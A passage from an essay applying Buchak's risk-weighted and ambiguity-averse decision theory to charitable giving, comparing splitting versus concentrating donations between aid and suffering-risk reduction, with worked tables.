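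| Gift | Possible gains | Expected gain | Risk-weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to one charity | 2 or 4, equally likely | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 to each | 2 (25%), 3 (50%) or 4 (25%) | 3 | About 2.6 |

Someone who maximises expected value has no reason to divide the money, but a risk-averse donor does, because dividing it makes the worst result less likely. The advantage is larger if exactly one of the two approaches must work well, because dividing the money then guarantees a gain of 3. Strict maximin favours dividing the money in that case, but is indifferent if both approaches could work poorly, since the worst gain is then 2 either way.

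Dividing money can also reduce ambiguity. Suppose a donor knows that one charity's approach has a 25 per cent chance of working well and the other's has a 75 per cent chance, but not which is which. Giving everything to one charity could have an expected gain as low as 2.5, while dividing the money has an expected gain of 3 either way. Choices within suffering-risk work may be similar. Research on today's language models may help most if powerful AI comes soon, and better political institutions may if it comes later.

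But a risk-avoidant donor may prefer to give everything to one charity rather than divide the money if that charity protects against a danger already present in the world, as someone without fire insurance might buy that before anything else. In Buchak's model of charitable giving, risk avoidance favours existential insurance over a steady programme such as malaria nets, while ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme.

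To see how the two attitudes combine, suppose the model's terrible event (worth −100) and wonderful event (worth 100) each have a 5 per cent probability. On a middling estimate, the insurance lowers the probability of the terrible event by one percentage point, and aid has the same expected value. The donor again uses r(p) = p², and takes a weighted average of the worst and best estimates of the insurance's effect.

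| What the insurance might do to the 5% risk | Weight on the best estimate needed to prefer insurance to aid |
|---|---|
| Cut it by 0.5 to 1.5 points | More than about 2% |
| Cut it by 0 to 2 points | More than about 26% |
| Anything from raising it by 1 point to cutting it by 3 | More than about 38% |

A donor who gives the best estimate less than half the weight is ambiguity-averse in Buchak's sense. So a donor can be averse to both risk and ambiguity and still prefer the insurance, even if it might backfire. But a donor who gives the best estimate a quarter of the weight would choose the insurance only in the first case. Evidence that suffering-risk work does no harm would not be enough to persuade this donor, but evidence that it is certain to cut the risk by at least half a point would be, even if the middling estimate of its benefits stayed the same.

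The right division also depends on what other people give. Buchak distinguishes between trying to do the most good with one's own money and with donors' combined money. If donors as a group already give far more to aid than to suffering-risk reduction, a cautious donor with the second aim might give only to suffering-risk reduction, to make the group's giving more balanced. That reasoning would no longer apply once enough other donors had done the same.
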